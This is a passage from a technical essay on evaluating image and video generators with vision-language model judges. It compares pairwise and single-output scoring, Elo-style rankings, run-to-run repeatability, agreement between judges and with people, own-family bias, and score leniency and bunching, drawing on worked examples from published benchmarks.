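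The judges also sometimes described an error in the explanation but left the score unchanged. To measure this, Khan and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the Gemini judge's explanations and asked whether they identified any mistake. Counting those that did as detections improved the results only slightly, more for single-output scoring than for pairwise choice. Lowering the score whenever the explanation mentions an error would therefore recover some misses, but the explanations don't mention most of the missed errors. Even this small gain may be overstated, since an explanation can mention some other mistake and overlook the planted one.

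### Agreement with people's choices

FOCUS tests whether judges find errors that researchers have planted. In *GenArena*, Li and colleagues instead compared both formats with people's choices between real outputs. For single-output scoring, they had the judge score both outputs separately and took the higher score as its choice. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, agreed with people:

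| Test set | Material | Separate scores | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-Bench | Image edits | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GenAI-Bench | Image edits | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| GenAI-Bench | Images from text | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | Videos | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Videos | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Pairwise choice improved the small Qwen model's results on every test set, by 4.5 to 25.4 percentage points. Two other general-purpose models also improved, but a model already trained to evaluate images fell slightly on EditScore-Bench, from 75.0% to 73.3%. With pairwise choice, the small Qwen model beat GPT-5's 75.5% on the same set, though GPT-5 had only scored the edits separately.

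Ties account for much of the largest gain from pairwise choice. When Qwen scored the two edits separately on EditScore-Bench, its scores ranked them correctly in 58.3% of cases and incorrectly in 18.2%. The edits tied in the remaining 23.5%, which Li and colleagues count as errors. Breaking ties at random would raise accuracy to about 70% (58.3 + 23.5/2). Pairwise choice would then add about 14 points instead of 25, which is still a substantial improvement.

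A second experiment, on the image edits in GenAI-Bench, shows how much information ties conceal. On pairs where people had a clear preference, Qwen called a tie nearly 40% of the time when the prompt allowed it, and its accuracy was 54.9%. When Qwen had to choose, its accuracy rose to 83.9%. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a 2026 study of text judges, similarly found that when two answers of unequal quality had received the same score, a pairwise judge nearly always picked one and was right 78.5% of the time.

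The judges in FOCUS had the opposite problem and hardly ever called a tie when they should have. Whether to allow ties therefore depends on the model, and a researcher can test the model on a few dozen pairs that people consider equal.

Li and colleagues also found pairwise choice more repeatable. Over five runs on outputs from GEdit-Bench, a set of image-editing tasks, alpha was 0.655 for pairwise choices and 0.517 for preferences derived from separate scores. The gains were similar on the three other sets they tested. The calculation treats a change from a tie to a win as no less serious than a change of winner. Separate scores often produce ties, so a change of a single point can count as a full disagreement. A stable choice also may not reflect a real difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested text judges, found that many choices flipped between runs when the answers had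 almost equal scores.

### From choices to a ranking

A developer usually wants to know which generator is best overall, which requires combining thousands of choices. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every generator a rating R. On the Elo scale, the model predicts that generator i will beat generator j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A model is expected to win 50% of comparisons against a model with the same rating and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. In the *GenArena* ranking for basic edits, GPT Image 1.5 has 1162 points and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 has 1065, so the judge is expected to prefer GPT Image 1.5 in about 64% of their comparisons.

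In chess, ratings change after every game. Suppose that generator A has 1000 points, generator B has 1100, and a single result can move a rating by at most 32 points. A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)), or 0.36. If A wins, its new rating is

1000 + 32 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1020.5

and B drops to 1079.5. If B had won, as expected, A would have lost only 32 × 0.36, or 11.5 points. A tie counts as half a win, so A would have gained 32 × (0.5 − 0.36), or 4.5 points.

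These updates depend on the order of the comparisons, which has no meaning for a fixed set of images. Li and colleagues therefore fit all the ratings at once, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. With only two generators, if A wins 75 of 100 comparisons, its odds of winning are 3 to 1 and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points.

How ties are treated can change the ratings considerably. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 2 to 1 and a lead of 120 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 60 wins to 40 and a lead of 70 points. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that in people's votes on chatbots, ties are most common between models of similar strength. Dropping them therefore makes close contests look more decisive than they are.

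A ranking can be fairly accurate even if many of the individual choices are wrong. Suppose that people prefer A's output for 70% of prompts, and that the judge matches people 68% of the time, whichever output they prefer. The judge would choose A for 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 57% of prompts. A's lead would shrink from 147 Elo points to 50, but A would still rank higher over enough prompts. The larger Qwen model that judged the full *GenArena* ranking matched 68.0% of human choices in a separate test, yet its ranking for basic edits had a correlation of 0.87 with LMArena, a leaderboard built from public votes. The correlation was only 0.50 for pictures composed from several reference images, which are closer to the task of keeping a character consistent. Li and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to simpler prompts on LMArena.

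### Where the 0.36 comes from

The best-known result from *GenArena* is another comparison with the LMArena leaderboard. On the prompts from GEdit-Bench, the pairwise ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the leaderboard, while a ranking by single-output scores had a correlation of 0.36. The gap is weaker evidence for pairwise judging than its size suggests, because the comparison covers just seven generators and the two rankings used different judges as well as different formats. Qwen3-VL 8B made the pairwise choices, and GPT-4.1 gave the single-output scores.

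Those scores also come from several papers. Li and colleagues evaluated Flux.2 themselves, but took the score for Nano Banana from one paper, the score for Flux.1 Kontext from a second and the other four scores from a third. Four of the seven scores lie between 7.10 and 7.56 out of 10, so small differences in procedure between the papers could easily change the ranking.

The four generators with scores from the same paper allow a fairer comparison. LMArena ranks them Qwen-Image-Edit, GPT Image 1, Bagel and Step1X-Edit. The single-output scores swap only the last two, giving a correlation of 0.8 with LMArena's ranking. The pairwise ratings swap both the first two and the last two, giving a correlation of 0.6. Four generators are far too few to show that single-output scoring is better, but they show how much the 0.36 depends on mixing scores from different sources. The accuracy results on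 human choices are much stronger evidence for pairwise choice, because they come from the same model judging the same outputs in both formats.

### The number of comparisons

Pairwise choice requires many more calls, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. For ten candidates, single-output scoring takes 10 calls and comparing every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains a judge to guide image generators, gives this as a reason to use single-output scores during generator training. Its judge still learns from pairwise preferences, which should help it tell similar images apart.

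The number of comparisons is less of a problem for a public ranking. Once the existing generators have been compared, a new one needs only one comparison with each of them per prompt. A program can also make fewer calls by comparing only some of the pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model can compare two generators through their results against others.

### Which continuation preserves more?

Pairwise choice can also help with consistency if the judge receives an earlier frame along with the two candidates. It then decides which candidate preserves more of that frame, so a candidate that shows a different person should lose even if it is the more beautiful picture.

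*GEditBench v2* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses pairwise comparison to judge image edits. The judge sees a source image, an instruction and two edits, and chooses the edit that better preserves everything outside the requested change. In a preliminary test with four VLMs, pairwise choices matched people's judgments of consistency more often than separate scores did. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model for the task. It chose correctly on 81.8% of 3,506 expert-labelled pairs, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.1 with the same prompt.

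A model can do well on a question about preservation by changing very little, as with the video editor VACE-1.3B. In their ranking of 16 editing models, GLM-Image has the highest rating for consistency, at 1109, but the lowest for following instructions, at 787. GPT Image 1.5 is first for following instructions, at 1260, and second to last for consistency, at 846. The judge therefore needs a separate question about whether the new frame shows what the story requires.

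Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, collected human choices for narrower questions. People saw a reference image and two outputs from image-editing, 3D or similar methods, then chose the output closer to the reference in one respect, such as lighting or pose. The researchers chose this format because people find it hard to give consistent similarity scores. The VLMs instead scored each output's similarity to the reference from 0 to 10, and the higher score counted as the choice. The best existing model fell 15.8 percentage points short of the rate at which people agreed with one another, and a model trained on similar human judgments still fell 10.0 points short. The study did not test how much of the gap would close if the VLMs chose directly.

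Choosing directly between images can be difficult even when the criterion is named. In *VisionQ*, which uses outputs from computer vision papers, the best of 21 judges picked the expected image in 68.6% of cases, compared with 32.2% for guessing. Always picking the image with the highest automatic quality score matched the expected choice in at most 41.7% of cases, so general image quality explains only a small part of the judge's success.

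*ViMax* (2026), a system that generates videos from scripts, uses a judge to choose among several candidate frames. The judge receives the candidates, reference images and a description of the intended picture, and picks the best candidate based on character consistency, layout consistency and match with the description. In the printed example, the judge gives the number of the winning image before the explanation, so the explanation may come too late to affect the choice. Picking a single winner can also hide a trade-off, such as when a candidate shows the right face in the wrong room.

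For the museum story, a prompt could ask for a separate choice on each feature. Suppose that picture R shows the woman at the display case, and that A and B are two attempts at a view from the far end of the gallery. This version is an illustration that no one has tested:

1. R is an earlier picture in a story. A and B are two attempts at the same later picture.
2. The woman is still in the same gallery and has not changed her clothes. The camera now looks from the far end of the room.
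3. Compare A with R, then compare B with R. Ignore differences that the new camera position explains, and ignore which picture is more attractive.
4. For the face, the clothes, the walls and doors, and the display case, name the visible details that match R or conflict with it.
5. For each feature, state which picture preserves more of R: "A", "B", "equal" or "cannot tell".
6. In A and in B separately, does the camera look from the far end of the room? Answer "yes", "no" or "unclear".

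Line 3 keeps the judge from comparing A only with B, which would hide any mistake both candidates share. Line 5 allows a tie because neither candidate should win when both are correct. A forced choice may work better for a judge like Qwen3-VL 8B, which declares a tie when the decision is close. Line 6 catches a candidate that wins on every feature by copying R.

The program should run the prompt twice, swapping A and B the second time and leaving R in place. Li and colleagues use this procedure for edits and record a tie if the two answers conflict. A conflict can mean that the candidates are equally good or that the judge favours one position, so it justifies withholding a preference but does not prove that the candidates are equal.

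The better of two pictures may still be wrong. If A shows a slightly different woman and B a completely different one, A preserves more of R, but neither belongs in the story. The system must therefore accept the chosen picture only if it passes a frame comparison with R. A finished storyboard, which has no other version to compare it with, must also pass this check.

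## Agreement across runs, across judges and with people

The same picture can pass a frame comparison in one run of a judge and fail in another, and the result can also depend on the judge model. Scores that agree across runs or across judge models can still be wrong, so researchers also compare them with people's judgments. A judge can give almost identical scores on every run and still disagree with people.

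*Vision2Code* has figures for all three. The benchmark tests whether a VLM can redraw a chart, a molecule or a page of text by writing a program. The judge compares the resulting picture with the original, so this is reference-guided scoring of single images. Two judges, Qwen3.5-122B and Kimi-K2.6, scored the work of nine models from 0 to 5:

| Comparison | Outputs | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
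| The same judge on two runs | 539 | 0.985 (Qwen), 0.983 (Kimi) |
| Qwen against Kimi | 4,845 | 0.936 |
| Judge against the average of four people | 180 | 0.836 (Qwen), 0.849 (Kimi) |

The three samples differ, so the gaps are only approximate, but the order makes sense. Two runs of one model have the same blind spots, two different models share some, and people may share none with the models.

Repeatability was high, but individual scores still changed somewhat between runs. Qwen's scores differed by an average of 0.089 points between two runs, and Kimi's by 0.157. About one in 20 of Qwen's scores and one in 15 of Kimi's changed by more than half a point, which is enough to change whether a borderline picture passes.

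### Repeatable and wrong

Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, found much larger gaps between repeatability and agreement with people. They used photographs of ten scenes, each rendered by seven methods that compress a wide range of brightness for an ordinary screen. That gives 210 pairs of renderings of the same scene. For each pair, six VLMs chose the image with more contrast, the more colourful image and the better image overall. Every model judged every pair three times. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the seven methods with a ranking from 20 people:

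| Judge | Contrast: trials that changed between runs | Contrast: rank correlation with people | Colourfulness: trials that changed between runs | Colourfulness: rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.90% | 0.54 | 0.95% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.54% | 0.79 | 6.03% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.44% | 0.75 | 8.89% | 0.77 |
| Grok-4.1 | 6.67% | 0.54 | 7.30% | 0.43 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 17.78% | 0.14 | 14.92% | 0.89 |
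| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.54% | 0.86 | 2.86% | 0.93 |

Claude was the most repeatable judge on both questions. For colourfulness, its ranking was also close to people's. For contrast, its choices were almost as repeatable, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.54 with people's, which is too low over seven methods to rule out chance. InternVL often gave different answers about colourfulness across runs, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, because the ranking pools hundreds of choices and much of the random error cancels out.

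The test involved pairwise choices between renderings of real photographs, so the figures do not apply to frame comparison. It still shows that repeatability alone is a poor reason to trust a judge, because a judge that always picked the first image would have had a change rate of zero. The same caution applies to the alpha values that Li and colleagues reported for *GenArena*.

A judge can also match people's overall ranking well while giving different weight to particular qualities. GPT-5.2 came closest to people on overall quality, with a correlation of 0.86. But when Mehmood and colleagues used contrast and colourfulness to predict the overall choices, people's choices depended more on colourfulness, while GPT-5.2's depended much more on contrast. GPT-5.2 could therefore disagree with people on images where the two qualities conflict, even though it matched them on this set.

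### What temperature zero guarantees

Mehmood and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, the default setting. Temperature controls how much chance enters the answer. At each step, a VLM gives every possible next piece of text a number z, and the probability of choosing piece i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring piece approaches 1, so a model at temperature zero always takes its favourite.

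Suppose a judge has a 55% chance of giving a pair of frames a 4 and a 45% chance of giving it a 3. At a temperature of 1, two runs agree only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). At a temperature of 0, the judge gives a 4 every time, which hides the uncertainty without reducing it. In this case, the average of many runs at a temperature of 1 would be more informative, because a score near 3.55 shows that 3 and 4 were almost equally likely.

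A judge may not produce identical output when it is run again on the same input. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a server that handles several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. If this happens early in the judge's reasoning, the rest of the explanation and the score may change. A provider may also update the model without changing its name, and some models do not let users set the temperature.

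Temperature zero also doesn't ensure that scores stay the same when the input changes. A judge may give the same score 100 times, then a different one after someone rewords a sentence or swaps the frames. So repeating a frame comparison with the frames swapped is a more demanding test than repeating it unchanged.

### Averaging several runs

If a judge's score varies randomly from run to run, averaging reduces the variation. Let b be the judge's bias on a particular input, meaning the error that remains however many times it runs, and let σ be the standard deviation of its scores between runs. The expected squared error of an average over k independent runs is

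b² + σ²/k

Suppose b is 0.5 points and σ is 0.6. The typical error (the square root of the formula) is 0.78 for one run, 0.57 for five and 0.50 for 100. Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs, and no number of runs brings the error below 0.5.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make yes-or-no verdicts less accurate, because it favors the judge's more frequent answer even when that answer is wrong. For example, if a judge correctly reports a missing window in 40% of runs, a majority vote of five runs is correct only 32% of the time.

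Averaging over many images also makes published scores look more repeatable. *MultiBanana* (Oshima, Miyake and colleagues, 2025) tested generators that combine up to eight reference pictures into one image, and scored the results with three random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices. The standard errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.042 on a ten-point scale, which makes the scores look almost perfectly repeatable.

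These figures appear to be for a generator's average over all the tasks with a given number of references, of which there are at least 390. A typical standard error of 0.02 over three seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.035 for the average (0.02 × √3). If scores on different images vary independently between runs, the standard deviation for one image could be √390 times as large, or about 0.7 points. The benchmark's averages can therefore be very stable even if a single image's score changes noticeably between runs. A developer deciding whether to redraw one picture needs to know how much the scores of single images vary.

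In the *Envision* benchmark, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o score every image sequence five times. Each sequence consists of four generated pictures of an event, such as one billiard ball striking another. GPT-4o receives the pictures with their prompts and scores nine criteria from 0 to 5, including whether objects and surroundings stay coherent over time. The researchers then calculate the mean, standard deviation, and highest and lowest scores for each criterion.

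The spread of scores across runs gives useful information that the mean does not. Scores of 1, 5, 3, 2 and 4 have the same mean as five scores of 3, but they vary so much that a person should check the sequence before anyone relies on its score. Five identical scores may still be wrong, because the judge may make the same mistake on every run.

### Agreement between judges

Using a different model is a stronger check than rerunning the same one, since it may not make the same mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini chose different images on only 10% of pairs when judging contrast, but Grok and InternVL differed on 65% when judging overall quality. Two judges guessing at random would differ on 50%, so Grok and InternVL tended to prefer opposite images. Random variation cannot explain this, because both were fairly repeatable on overall quality, with change rates of about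 8% and 13%.

Agreement between judges also depends on the criterion. In *MultiBanana*, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 correlated at 0.65 overall but at only 0.55 for consistency with the reference pictures, the lowest of the five criteria. That criterion is also the closest to frame comparison, since the judge has to decide whether a subject still looks like itself in a new picture.

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) used a jury of three judges to assess altered photographs. Four AI image editors and two older rule-based tools added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 daytime pictures from car-mounted cameras. Each judge saw the original beside the altered version and accepted the alteration only if the weather looked real and the rest of the scene was preserved. This resembles a frame comparison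 in which one change is expected and all others are faults.

Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 75.9% of the altered photographs, GPT-4o 72.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.8%. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 between Claude and Gemini. The low kappa between Claude and Gemini probably reflects the gap in their acceptance rates more than differences in what they detected in the pictures.

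If Gemini had accepted only photographs that Claude also accepted, the two would have differed on 32.1% of the photographs (75.9 − 43.8) and agreed on 67.9%. Chance agreement at these rates is 46.8%, so kappa would have been

(0.679 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468) ≈ 0.40

The actual 0.37 is very close to this maximum. Claude must have accepted and Gemini rejected about a third of all the photographs, while the reverse happened for fewer than 1%. The two judges largely agreed about which photographs were better, but Gemini was stricter. If the judges gave scores, a developer could correct for this by moving the pass mark, but a disagreement about ranking would be harder to fix.

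The judges also assessed 160 real photographs of bad weather. Kappa was only 0.13 to 0.33, mostly because they rejected so few of the photographs. GPT-4o rejected about 13, Claude five and Gemini one. The published rates imply that Claude and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on about 91% of the real photographs and 88% of the altered ones, yet their kappa was 0.19 on the real ones and 0.69 on the altered ones. Ruck and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the low kappa, that the judges have different thresholds even for real pictures.

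Because the study has no human ratings of these photographs, it cannot show whether Gemini rejected good pictures or noticed faults that the other judges missed. A majority vote would match the verdicts of the two more generous judges, but that would not be evidence that they are right.

### Preference for a model family's own outputs

Ruck and colleagues found no sign that judges favour pictures from their own company's generator, as they might if similar training data shaped both models. The ranking of the methods stayed the same when they left out every case in which the judge and generator came from the same company. They also describe Gemini as self-critical, because it accepted 65% of the rain scenes from Google's generator, while the jury as a whole accepted 87%.

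That description ignores how severe Gemini was with everyone. A fairer test compares how far it marked down its own company's images with how far it marked down the others:

| Image editor | Accepted by Gemini | Accepted by Claude and GPT-4o (average) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 85.0% | 99.7% | −14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 98.1% | −23.7 |
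| GPT-Image-1 | 62.5% | 97.5% | −35.0 |
| Flux Kontext | 38.1% | 74.8% | −36.7 |

Gemini scored Google's images an average of 24 points lower than the other judges did, and it scored images from the three rival editors, from OpenAI and Flux, about 29 points lower. With 160 images from each editor, this 5-point gap is too small to show that Gemini favours Google's images, and it certainly does not show that Gemini is harsher on them than on its rivals' images.

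The evidence about GPT-4o is weaker because the published figures conflict. In one set, GPT-4o accepted an average of 86% of the images from OpenAI's editor over the four conditions. In the table above, the average for GPT-4o and Claude together is 97.5% for the same images. These figures can't both be right, because Claude would have had to accept more than 100% of the images.

*Vision2Code* offers a cleaner comparison, since both its judges come from the same families as some of the models they score. If each judge favoured its own family, replacing Qwen with Kimi as the judge should raise the Kimi models' scores and lower the Qwen models' scores. Instead, the average scores of the two Kimi-K2.5 versions fell by 0.15 and 0.23 points, while those of the two large Qwen models fell by 0.14 and 0.25. The order of the nine models also stayed the same. However, these models wrote programs, and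 a plotting library drew the pictures, so any visual style that a family shares would be less apparent than in images from a generator.

In *Envision*, GPT-4o is both the judge and the top-ranked generator, with 73.8 points out of 100 against 67.2 for the runner-up. It may well deserve first place, but neither the repeated runs nor the comparison with human experts would reveal a bias toward its own images. The bias would recur in all five runs, and GPT-4o made all the images used in the human comparison. Detecting it would require people and a second judge to score images from several generators.

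### Single outputs and whole generators

Agreement at system level means agreement on the average scores or ranks of whole generators, while agreement at item level concerns individual outputs. The first can be high when the second is low. Suppose two judges score three pictures from generator A and three from generator B:

| Picture | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, first picture | 5 | 3 |
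| A, second picture | 3 | 4 |
| A, third picture | 4 | 5 |
| **Average for A** | **4** | **4** |
| B, first picture | 1 | 3 |
| B, second picture | 2 | 1 |
| B, third picture | 3 | 2 |
| **Average for B** | **2** | **2** |

The judges agree perfectly on the averages, but their scores for the six pictures have a correlation of only 0.4. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the generators. Among pictures from a single generator, the correlation is −0.5, so the judges tend to disagree about which are better.

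In *Vision2Code*, the correlation between the two judges, Qwen and Kimi, was 0.999 for the nine models' average scores and 0.936 for single outputs. The correlation is higher for the averages because averaging cancels most of the random disagreement between the judges. If their scores for one picture differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between their averages over 539 pictures has a standard deviation of 0.5/√539, or about 0.02. The models' averages under Qwen run from 1.60 to 4.12, so differences of 0.02 hardly affect the correlation. Kimi generally scored lower than Qwen, but a constant shift doesn't change the correlation.

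The item-level figure is probably too high as well. Any program that failed to produce a picture got a 0 by rule, without either VLM judging it. The nine models' outputs included 502 such failures, and the correlation appears to include them, judging by the total of 4,845. If so, the judges automatically agree on a score of 0 for about a tenth of the outputs.

System-level agreement is enough for a company choosing an image generator. A program that decides which shot of a storyboard to redraw acts on single scores, so the relevant measure is the item-level correlation among pictures from the generator it uses. Papers rarely report this correlation.

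With only a few generators, a judge can match people's ranking by luck. Three generators can be ranked in six ways, so a judge that ranks them at random matches people's order one time in six. With four generators the chance is one in 24, and with five it is one in 120. A perfect match on five is unlikely to be pure luck, but a fairly unreliable judge could still achieve it.

Suppose four generators are fairly close in quality, and the judge has an 80% chance of ordering each neighbouring pair correctly. If these chances are independent, it orders all three neighbouring pairs correctly with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The judge therefore has about an even chance of reaching a rank correlation of 1.0, even though it gets one in five close comparisons wrong on average.

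A perfect score is even easier to get when the generators differ widely. Ruck and colleagues found the same order for the top four editors whether they used Gemini alone, the other two judges or all three. The full jury's acceptance rates ranged from 62.6% to 94.8% for those editors and were below 27% for the rule-based tools, so almost any sensible measure would separate the two groups. The nine models in *Vision2Code* are a better test, since 362,880 orders are possible and the top two differ by only 0.02 points under Qwen. Even there, most of the gaps are large.

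Researchers can test how stable a ranking of generators is by recalculating it on many random samples of the prompts. If two generators often swap places, their order is uncertain, even if the overall ranking correlates strongly with human judgments. Researchers can also recalculate that correlation without the best and worst generators. If it drops sharply, it depended mainly on comparisons between generators that were easy to tell apart.

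### How close judges come to people

People also disagree with one another, so a judge's correlation with human ratings should be compared with the correlation between people. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) reports both. It tests how well generators combine reference pictures with visual instructions, such as boxes for the layout or an arrow for the direction of light. People and VLMs gave 168 randomly sampled images scores out of 10 on six criteria, including consistency with the references. For the average score, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 0.80 between people.

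With 168 images, the 95% interval for GPT-5 runs from about 0.71 to 0.83, which includes the figure for agreement between people. GPT-5 may therefore agree with people as closely as they agree with each other, at least on the total over six criteria. That total can hide disagreement on a single criterion.

Such comparisons also depend on whether the judge is up against one person or an average of several. An average contains less random error, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. In *Vision2Code*, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. It was 0.753 for a single annotator and 0.924 for the average of four. If the annotators' errors are independent, a fifth person's correlation with that average should be roughly

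√(0.753 × 0.924) ≈ 0.83

The judges reached 0.836 and 0.849, about as well as one more annotator would have done. Adding annotators improves the average because different people make partly different mistakes, whereas running one judge again mostly repeats its mistakes.

The choice of images affects the correlation too. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of s, and the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of e. The correlation between the two is

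s / √(s² + e²)

If the judge's error e is 1.5 points and the images vary widely, with s at 2, the correlation is 0.8. If the images all come from similar generators and s is only 0.75, the same error gives a correlation of 0.45. The generators in *VIF-Bench* have average scores from 3.9 to 7.6 out of 10, so its sample probably contains many images whose quality is easy to tell apart. A developer comparing two drafts of the same frame should expect a weaker correlation.

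Small human checks leave a lot of uncertainty. In *MultiBanana*, three people rated just 32 images, and their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.69 with GPT-5's and 0.57 with Gemini 2.5's. The 95% intervals are about 0.46 to 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.28 to 0.77 for Gemini 2.5, so the check cannot establish which judge is better. For *Envision*, five experts with doctorates assessed 50 sequences in each subject area. Tian and colleagues describe the experts' agreement with GPT-4o as strong, but readers cannot compare that description with the correlations in other studies. Some human checks, such as the one for SceneMemBench, include no figure for agreement among the raters, although people may well differ over a question as open as whether a story is coherent.

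*Vision2Code* also tested whether a specific rubric brings a judge closer to people. One version used the same four criteria for every image: core information, layout, text and completeness. The other had criteria written for each of the 15 datasets, such as the direction of arrows in a graph. It also gave the criteria different weights and capped the total when an important one scored badly. The table shows Pearson correlations with the average of the four annotators:

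| Rubric | Qwen3.5-122B | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The same criteria for every image | 0.785 | 0.807 |
| Specific criteria without caps | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| Specific criteria with caps and equal weights | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| Specific criteria with caps and chosen weights | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The full rubric raised the correlation by 0.051 for Qwen and 0.042 for Kimi, and roughly two fifths of each gain disappeared without the caps. Choosing the weights carefully made almost no difference. The specific rubric raised Kimi's rank correlation by about the same amount (from 0.820 to 0.861), but barely raised Qwen's (from 0.817 to 0.826). For a storyboard, this suggests spending more effort on the criteria and on rules for serious faults, such as the wrong face, than on the exact weights.

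### High correlation with missed errors

A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's even if the judge misses every instance of a particular fault. Suppose people score 100 pairs of frames and take off two points for each of the ten pairs in which a window has vanished. The judge misses the vanished window every time but otherwise gives the same scores as people.

Let the scores for everything except the window have a standard deviation of 1.2, and suppose the missing windows are unrelated to those scores. The two-point penalty adds a variance of 2² × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.36, to the human scores. The correlation is then

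√(1.44 / (1.44 + 0.36)) ≈ 0.89

This is higher than either judge's correlation with people in *Vision2Code*, although the judge detects none of the missing windows. Rarer faults affect the correlation less. If the fault occurs in two pairs out of 100, the correlation is 0.97.

Correlation therefore cannot replace a perturbation test like the one Khan and colleagues ran. *Vision2Code* used both methods. It took 71 pictures that both judges had scored at least 4.5 out of 5, introduced one error into each picture's program, and checked whether the score for the affected criterion fell. That score fell in 65 cases for Qwen and 68 for Kimi, by an average of more than two points. The total score fell in 66 cases for Qwen and all 71 for Kimi.

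These detection rates are high, much higher than the correlations with people alone would have suggested. The judges had the advantage of a correct picture for comparison, a rubric written for that type of image, and pictures that were almost perfect before the change. They mostly missed changes in geometry, such as a shortened side of a trapezoid or a broken corner in a parallelogram. Qwen also missed a gap in a circuit and a bar removed from a chart.

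A similar test for frame comparison would start with pairs that people consider consistent. Researchers would remove a window from one frame, change a collar or move a door, and count each type of fault separately. They would also need unaltered pairs with ordinary changes in camera angle, because a judge that reported a fault in every pair would find all the planted ones.

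## Leniency, severity and scores that bunch together

Correlation ignores a constant shift in a judge's scores, but the same shift can decide whether a frame passes. Leniency is the average signed difference between the judge's scores j and the human scores h for the same n outputs:

leniency = Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ) / n

A positive result means that the judge scores higher than people, and a negative one means that it is more severe. Bunching is a different fault, in which the judge uses only part of the scale. Suppose people give four pairs of frames 5, 4, 3 and 2:

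| Judge | Scores | Leniency | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 point, on a scale that ends at 10 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | +1 | The order stays the same |
| Adds 1.5 points, on a scale that ends at 5 | 5, 5, 4.5, 3.5 | +1 | The best two pairs tie |
| Bunches its scores around the middle | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 0 | The best two tie, and so do the worst two |

Leniency matters most when a program uses a pass mark. With a pass mark of 4, people pass two pairs and each lenient judge passes three. If the program only has to find the best pair, adding a point does no harm until scores reach the top of the scale. The second judge also looks less lenient than it is, because the top of the scale cuts off part of the 1.5 points.

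With a pass mark of 4, the bunching judge passes the same two pairs as people do, but it gives both the same score, so its scores don't show which is better. Its leniency is zero because it scores the best pair one point lower than people do and the worst pair one point higher, and these errors cancel out.

### Bunching or weak agreement?

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, looked for this pattern in scores for written answers about images. One person had rated each of about 5,700 answers from 1 to 5. The table shows how far three judges were from the human score on average:

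| Human score | LLaVA-Critic 7B | Phi-4 15B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.98 | +0.89 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.34 | +0.23 |
| 5 | −0.74 | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| All answers | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |

Gemini's overall leniency is close to zero, but it overrates the worst answers and underrates the best by almost a point. Kumar and colleagues describe this as compression toward the middle of the scale.

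Weak agreement can produce the same pattern without any bunching. A judge that scored at random across the whole scale would also overrate answers people gave a 1 and underrate those they gave a 5. The published averages and correlations imply that Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for people's. Gemini therefore used more of the scale than people did but often disagreed with them. For Phi-4, the figure is about 1.1, which suggests mild bunching. Comparing the two spreads directly is a better test for bunching than looking at the errors at each human score.

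Measures that allow a margin of error can miss both a lenient or severe judge and one whose scores bunch together. A judge that gave every answer in this collection a 4 would match the human score exactly 31% of the time and come within a point 76% of the time. The three real judges matched exactly on 32% to 34% and came within a point on 70% to 76%. *ACE-LoRA* (2026), on image editing, counts a judge's score as a match if it is within a point of the human one, so a judge that was always a point too generous would get a perfect result. The study also checks whether people and the judge rank pairs of edits the same way, a test that a constant judge would fail. They agreed on about 83% of pairs for overall quality.

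### ImagenWorld

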